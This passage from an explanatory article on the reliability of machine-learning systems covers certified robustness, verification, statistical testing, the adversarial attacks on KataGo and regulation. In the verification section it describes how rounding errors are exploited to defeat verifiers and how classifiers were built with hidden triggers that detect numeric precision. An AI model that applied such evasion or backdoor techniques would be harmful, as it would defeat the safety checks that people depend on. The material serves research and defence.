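To see why, suppose that the base classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "turtle". Adding a perturbation δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The share of turtle answers falls most if all the other answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because the shift then pushes the cloud straight towards them. For the original share to be p, this boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image, the same distance as in the earlier formula for flat boundaries. After the shift, the share is

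Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, at ‖δ‖₂ = R. Any other arrangement of the wrong answers leaves a larger share of turtles.

Smoothing doesn't change the base classifier's boundary if it is flat. With a jagged boundary, the base classifier may make errors much closer to the image, but too few to change the majority vote.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, a perturbation of length R changes each value by 0.003, less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. If an attacker concentrates the change instead, even a perturbation of length 1 can alter 100 values by about 25 levels each. The noise is far larger, with a typical length of 194.

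Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. Each certificate had at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound stays below 1, which limits R to about 3.8σ.

In 2019, this was the only method that could certify classifiers on full-sized ImageNet photographs. On 500 test images, the certified accuracy was 49 percent for a radius of 0.5, 37 percent for a radius of 1 and 12 percent for a radius of 3. The ordinary accuracy of the classifiers used for these radii fell from 67 to 57 to 44 percent, because larger radii require more noise, which hides more of the picture. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

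Classifying an image without computing a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the program declined to answer for 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. The certificate applies to the vote over all possible noise, but a real program samples only some of that noise, so it may answer on one run and decline on the next for the same image, unless the software reuses the same random numbers. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can also make the vote close enough that the program often declines.

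### Rounding errors that break a proof

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real programs round. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's own rounding left its results without a full guarantee. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit such gaps. They found images that a network misclassified although the verifier MIPVerify had declared this impossible. They constructed them from MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures in three steps:

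1. They dimmed a picture until the verifier could only just prove it robust. Dimming it by less than a ten-millionth more made the proof fail.
2. They used the verifier to find a perturbed version, within the budget, with almost the smallest possible score margin. The margin was now so small that rounding errors could outweigh it.
3. They changed small patches of this image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per value, and kept the changes that lowered the margin in the running program, until the answer flipped.

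Different programs for the same network round numbers differently, so each needed its own search. Dimming the pictures brought them extremely close to the limit of what the verifier could prove, and few ordinary photographs would lie that close. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also describes failures within the certified radius around unaltered test images.

An attacker who supplies the network can do far more damage. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built hidden detectors into an MNIST classifier. One detects the arithmetic precision by computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding removes the 1, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. This result switches the network between normal and malicious behaviour. The same weights gave 98.11 percent accuracy at one precision and 0.11 percent at the other.

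Other detectors responded to the order in which numbers were added. One network, running in the software package PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 0.11 percent accurate when it received images one at a time and 98.11 percent accurate when it received them in batches of ten, so testing it only in batches would not have revealed the problem.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on these networks. All of them wrongly certified images for the networks that detect precision. They all caught the easiest of the three order-detecting networks and missed the hardest. Missing the hardest is less serious in practice, because none of the eight computing environments the researchers tried triggered the hidden behaviour. But it still shows that the verifiers did not cover every order of addition a computer might use.

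One remedy is for the verifier to use the same precision and order of additions as the deployed program, and to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic then gives correct bounds for sums. This requires a program that always adds in the same order, as the repeatable language-model servers do. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the most extreme result that any order can produce, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

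Another remedy is to avoid floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting a verifier's settings is not enough, and they recommend quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers that a computer can handle as integers. Integer addition gives the same total in any order as long as the numbers fit in memory.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed set, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy the conditions exactly and ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalize another tool's proof. These rules make the judgement repeatable, but Ladner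 and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still be judged differently on another system.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the set of changes it specifies. Suppose a verifier proves that changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels never alters a picture's label. Shifting the picture by one pixel could still alter the label, because pixel values at an edge can then change by far more than two levels. Proofs for more realistic changes exist but tend to cover very small ones. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in a set of problems about a camera moving through a room, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree.

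The original answer may also be wrong. A verifier can correctly prove that a network classifies a turtle as a rifle under every allowed perturbation. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by counting only correct answers, but measuring it requires a correct label for each image. A new photograph usually has no such label, so a certificate guarantees only that no allowed perturbation will change the network's answer.

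The right property is harder to state for text. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, the designers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them all. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 refuted properties do not mean that 662 sentences have a harmful rewording.

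People can also choose the wrong property to check. The second ACAS Xu property, which ruled out the worst score for "clear of conflict", failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the failures were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the other aircraft is far away. Proving that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead also does not show that following its advice prevents a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move as well. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of that motion.

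## What test results can support in a reliability claim

People call AI systems "reliable" based on very different kinds of evidence. For example, running one picture through a classifier a thousand times can show that the classifier is deterministic, but not that its answer is correct. A reliability claim is testable only if it states which inputs it covers and what counts as a failure. It also matters whether someone could choose inputs to cause a failure.

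### Five different claims

The table separates five claims that often go under the same name.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The system is repeatable | Repeated runs of the same inputs on the deployed hardware and software, under varying load | The answer is right, or stays the same for a slightly different input |
| It is 99 percent accurate on a test set | Correctly labelled examples that played no part in training or choosing the model | It is as accurate on inputs from another source |
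| It fails at most once in 1,000 uses in a stated setting | A large random sample of inputs from that setting, and a definition of failure | It fails as rarely elsewhere, or when someone is trying to make it fail |
| It resists known attacks | Results for named attacks, adapted to the system's defences, within a stated budget | It resists attacks that nobody has tried |
| Its answer is provably stable | A proof that covers the stated changes and the arithmetic of the deployed program | The answer is right, or survives other changes |

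Establishing one of these claims does not necessarily establish the others. The program that answers "rifle" to every input, for example, is repeatable and provably stable but useless for classifying photographs of turtles. Most ordinarily trained image classifiers have a low failure rate in normal use but no resistance to attack.

Developers report accuracy on a test set more often than any other figure, and it becomes less trustworthy the more they use the set to choose between models. Suppose a team tests 100 models on the same 1,000 images, and each model's true accuracy is 90 percent. Each score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best score will typically be about 92.4 percent, even though the model that earned it is no better than the rest.

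### How much a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each input, and a tester tries N independent inputs. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

If N tests produce no failures, they support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a thousand tests, the bound is 0.3 percent. If the true rate were higher, all thousand tests would pass less than 5 percent of the time. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to about 6.3/N.

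Testing alone therefore cannot practically establish very low failure rates. Certification of large airliners aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any single cause. Showing this by the rule of three would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers rely instead on design analysis, backup components, and proofs where possible.

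The rule also assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the inputs in use. Running a deterministic classifier 1,000 times on one photograph counts as a single trial, because every run gives the same result. A thousand consecutive frames from one drive count as far fewer than 1,000 independent trials, because neighbouring frames look alike. If developers repair a failure and then test again on the inputs that guided the repair, those inputs no longer count as a random sample.

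Detecting small differences between systems also takes many trials. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, a September 2026 paper on programs that play a digital card game, gives a margin of plus or minus 3 percentage points for a win rate over 1,000 games. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,600 games. The paper also describes fixing the number of games in advance, which prevents an experimenter from stopping when the results happen to look favorable.

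### Reliability depends on the mix of inputs

If an operational profile divides the inputs into types, and type i makes up a share pᵢ of the inputs and gets a correct answer with probability sᵢ, then

reliability = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ.

The classifier failed on 98 percent of photographs of the printed turtle. Suppose a classifier fails at that rate on all adversarial objects and on 0.1 percent of ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate then depends mostly on how common adversarial objects are.

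| Share of adversarial objects | Failures on ordinary objects | Failures on adversarial objects | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.098% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.099% | 0.98% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 9.8% | 9.9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Even when only one object in a thousand is adversarial, these objects cause about half of all failures. The 98 percent comes from a single print, but using the printed baseball's 90 percent instead would lower the last figure only from 9.9 to 9.1 percent, much less than the difference between rows.

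The share of adversarial objects is usually the least certain number in the calculation. It may be zero when a system goes into use and rise after somebody publishes a way to fool it. A test sample can also miss these objects. If they make up 0.1 percent of inputs, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none about 37 percent of the time, and a tester who looks only at that sample will report the figure in the first row.

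A reliability claim also depends on whether it counts images or items. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a visual inspection system that is right on 95 percent of images but needs up to 30 images to cover one item. With 30 images, the chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. To get 95 percent of such items entirely right, the system would have to be right on about 99.8 percent of images. Both calculations assume independent errors. Images of the same item probably share lighting and surface, so their errors are likely to cluster, and fewer than 78.5 percent of items would then have an error.

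### KataGo and the opponents trained to beat it

In the card-game study, programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to beat it, though the researchers ran that training only once per program. The best-documented case of this kind is KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than people do.

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

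In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo running without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new adversary against the repaired program, it exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost to this adversary in 95.7 percent of games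 with the new rule and 97.3 percent without it.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped, but at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, so KataGo's strength against normal opponents did not predict its results against this one. The adversary attacks by making legal moves, not by slightly perturbing an input, so a perturbation budget would not have covered the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which is a very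 large advantage.

### Win rates before and after repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. By the rule of three, this result supports the claim that that adversary's win rate is at most about 6 percent.

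Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program. The retrained adversary won 47 percent of 400 games, although KataGo was now searching 128 times as much. The 6 percent bound was valid only for games against the old adversary, because the retrained one produced different positions.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. The figures for December 2023 at 65,536 visits come from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

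| Program attacked | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | The same adversary | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
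| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Version after nine rounds of attack and repair | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| The same version | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same version | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Version with a transformer network | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new attack without a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues trained this adversary with 6 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

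The nine-round repair alternated between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to beat the adversary. Given enough search, the final version won almost all its games against the adversaries it had trained on. A newly trained adversary still beat it 81 percent of the time at 512 visits of search, using less than 5 percent of the program's training computation. That adversary won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, and a tester who stopped there might have concluded that search solved the problem. But the adversary from the last round won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

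KataGo's standard network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. The transformer version doesn't have this restriction, but it still lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program mostly faces opponents that play the way it does.

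The repairs did increase the computation needed for an attack, and defending against any one fixed adversary took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore define one kind of robustness by how much computation an attacker needs to train a winning adversary. Such a claim is easier to support than "resists attack". For example, a tester can report that an attacker using a given method and amount of computation found no successful attack, and a reader can judge whether real attackers are likely to have more computation.

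A similar pattern occurs in neural networks that diagnose errors in quantum computers. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports training an attacking program to find small input changes that made one such network fail, then retraining the network on them. Successful attacks at the network's weakest point fell by 96 percent, from 36,610 to 1,339, while ordinary accuracy fell from about 96 to 94.5 percent. A new attacking program then found another weak point, which accounted for most of the remaining successes. The 96 percent reduction therefore applies to one weakness, and the network's overall vulnerability fell by less.

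### A human win that tested something else

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. People using the ring attack had beaten KataGo years earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat it.

The handicap and time limits also favored Shin. According to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, Shin started the deciding game with two extra stones and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The extra stones gave Shin an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99 percent chance of winning before the first move. Shin won by 11.5 points, so KataGo made up seven points of that estimated lead. The report describes a steady contest over territory, which does not resemble the ring attack.

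Three games are also too few to estimate a win rate precisely. With two wins out of three, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9 to 99 percent. The result is evidence about how well the best human plays with a two-stone start, but it doesn't show whether KataGo's developers have since removed the weaknesses that Tseng and colleagues found.

### Do inherent errors rule out high-stakes uses?

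KataGo's losses were harmless, but the same kind of failure in a weapon could kill people. Stadelmann and colleagues argue that errors are inherent in machine learning, because a trained model gives the most plausible answer according to its training data, and that answer is sometimes wrong. They add that these errors differ from human ones and often come with high confidence, so good test accuracy is not enough to justify trusting a model in deployment.

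Stadelmann and colleagues do not reject all high-stakes uses, although people sometimes cite this kind of argument to do so. They want operators who understand how such models fail, can check results independently and take an active part in decisions. They propose training soldiers and AI systems together in realistic exercises, so that operators learn when to distrust the system.

Inherent errors are, on their own, a weak reason for a ban. Human judgement and mechanical parts fail too, and engineers use both in dangerous settings when the failure rate is low enough and something limits the damage. Inherent errors are a stronger reason to doubt claims of very low failure rates. By the rule of three, even a million independent tests without a failure support only an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate, and only under the test conditions. Stadelmann and colleagues give the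 hypothetical case of a targeting system that recognizes a pattern of activity from earlier conflicts at a site that now serves civilians. The earlier test results could all be accurate and still not apply, because the operational profile has changed.

Describing models as "stochastic" can mislead, because a frozen classifier repeats its mistake on a given picture every time. An operator can't correct the mistake by running the classifier again and taking a majority vote. A useful check has to come from a different source, such as another sensor or a person who looks at the scene.

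Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, warn that an enemy could deliberately cause recognition errors in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They cite the printed turtle and the school bus that AlexNet labelled an ostrich as examples. They argue that no patch is available, because the attacks exploit inherent weaknesses of deep learning. A human operator would not mistake a bus for an ostrich, so they want human control as a "fail-safe", along with precautionary rules.

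They do not call for a ban on every military use either. They build on the International Committee of the Red Cross's position, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and regulate the rest. They also say that purely defensive systems against objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome, are not considered problematic. Yet an enemy also chooses the inputs to Iron Dome, and the system reacts too fast for a person to check each decision. The exemption makes sense only if the harm an error can do matters as much as the possibility of error.

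The claim that no patch exists is partly right. Adversarial training makes classifiers much harder to fool with small perturbations. But the repairs to KataGo kept failing against new adversaries, even though Go has fixed rules and a limited choice of moves. Nobody has shown that a defence can stop a determined opponent who is free to look for new attacks, and a weapon would face such opponents.

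The examples are less direct evidence about weapons. An enemy would usually have to alter physical objects and rely on an attack developed on another network, which rarely worked in the tests on commercial cars. A bus labelled "ostrich" would not obviously become a target. The dangerous errors would be labelling a bus as a military vehicle or ignoring a real military vehicle. Targeted attacks can in principle cause both, so the concern is reasonable, but estimating the risk realistically would require testing for those errors with the sensors and networks that armies use.

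A human fail-safe also needs enough information to check the system's output. An operator can correct the label "rifle" if they see the turtle, but not if they receive only the label. Stadelmann and colleagues cite research showing that people under time pressure tend to approve a machine's output without checking it, especially if it is usually right. If a reliability claim includes a human check, testers should therefore measure how often operators catch the system's errors at realistic speed and workload. If the classifier fails on 1 percent of inputs and operators catch half of those failures, the combined failure rate is 0.5 percent, provided the operators don't also overrule correct answers.

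### Do worst cases matter without an attacker?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most research on defences studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security problem. Few real attackers have to keep their changes imperceptible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down, and a car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody is attacking. On this view, researchers should first say who the attacker is and what that attacker can do. Where nobody chooses the inputs, the relevant measure is the failure rate on realistic inputs.

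In the operational-profile formula, the 98 percent failure rate of adversarial objects adds nothing to the overall failure rate if none of the inputs are adversarial objects. Experiments by Sutton and colleagues showed that the share of images vulnerable to a chosen perturbation is a very poor estimate of the ordinary failure rate.

The KataGo attack supports the point about realistic attackers, because a proof that KataGo's evaluation was stable when one stone moved would not have prevented it. In many settings, attackers can use ordinary inputs. If a classifier fails on 0.1 percent of ordinary photographs, an attacker who can test it freely will find an error after about 1,000 tries on average. Because the classifier is deterministic, the attacker can then resubmit that photograph with a failure rate of 100 percent, even though the published accuracy of 99.9 percent is correct.

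The assumption that nobody chooses the inputs can stop being true without any change to the system. For example, a photo-sorting program has no attackers until a shop uses it to detect stolen goods. Ordinary conditions can also produce inputs that look designed to cause errors, such as the fences that confuse stereo cameras. Searching for worst cases can therefore help a developer who has no attacker in mind, as long as they then measure how often such inputs occur.

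Failure rates also don't measure how much harm failures do, so rare failures can account for most of the expected harm while barely changing the overall rate. If inputs of type i make up a share pᵢ of all inputs, succeed at rate sᵢ, and do harm cᵢ each time they fail, the expected harm per use is the sum of pᵢ(1 − sᵢ)cᵢ. Suppose adversarial objects make up one input in 100,000 and fail 98 percent of the time. They raise the overall failure rate only from 0.1 to about 0.101 percent. But if each of those failures does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, they account for about 91 percent of the expected harm.

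The two positions conflict less than they seem. In war, an opponent tries to choose the inputs, so the test Gilmer and colleagues propose raises the same concern that Amoroso and colleagues have. For a system that sorts parts in a closed factory, the ordinary failure rate is the better guide. Most disagreement is likely to be about systems in between, such as cars and public chatbots, where almost all users are harmless but anyone can supply an input.

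### What official texts ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and policing, as well as safety components of some products. Providers have to state each system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. They also have to make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against people who try to exploit its weaknesses. The attacks they should address, where appropriate, include adversarial examples.

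Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, perturbation budget or failure rate. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds that suit the intended purpose. Such a threshold comes close to a failure rate for a stated use, but providers define it themselves before testing. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves the dispute over weapons to other law.

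These duties do not yet apply. High-risk systems were originally due to comply from August 2026, or from August 2027 if they belong to products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), as a voluntary reference. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage at which they occur. Adversarial examples are "evasion" attacks, which change the input to a finished model, while poisoning attacks corrupt its training. For language models, the taxonomy also covers instructions that an attacker hides in a web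 page or document. These categories help a tester replace "resists known attacks" with a precise claim, such as "resists evasion by someone who can query the system but can't see its weights". NIST lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion, and warns that each has drawbacks and limits.

European aviation guidance comes closest to separating the different claims. EASA's non-binding concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02) asks developers to define a system's operating conditions. They should then check its stability across those conditions, for example when sensor readings fluctuate slightly, and separately check its robustness in adverse conditions, such as rare or extreme inputs. EASA asks for these checks on both the trained model and the version that will run on the aircraft, because converting a network to different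 hardware or number formats can change its outputs.
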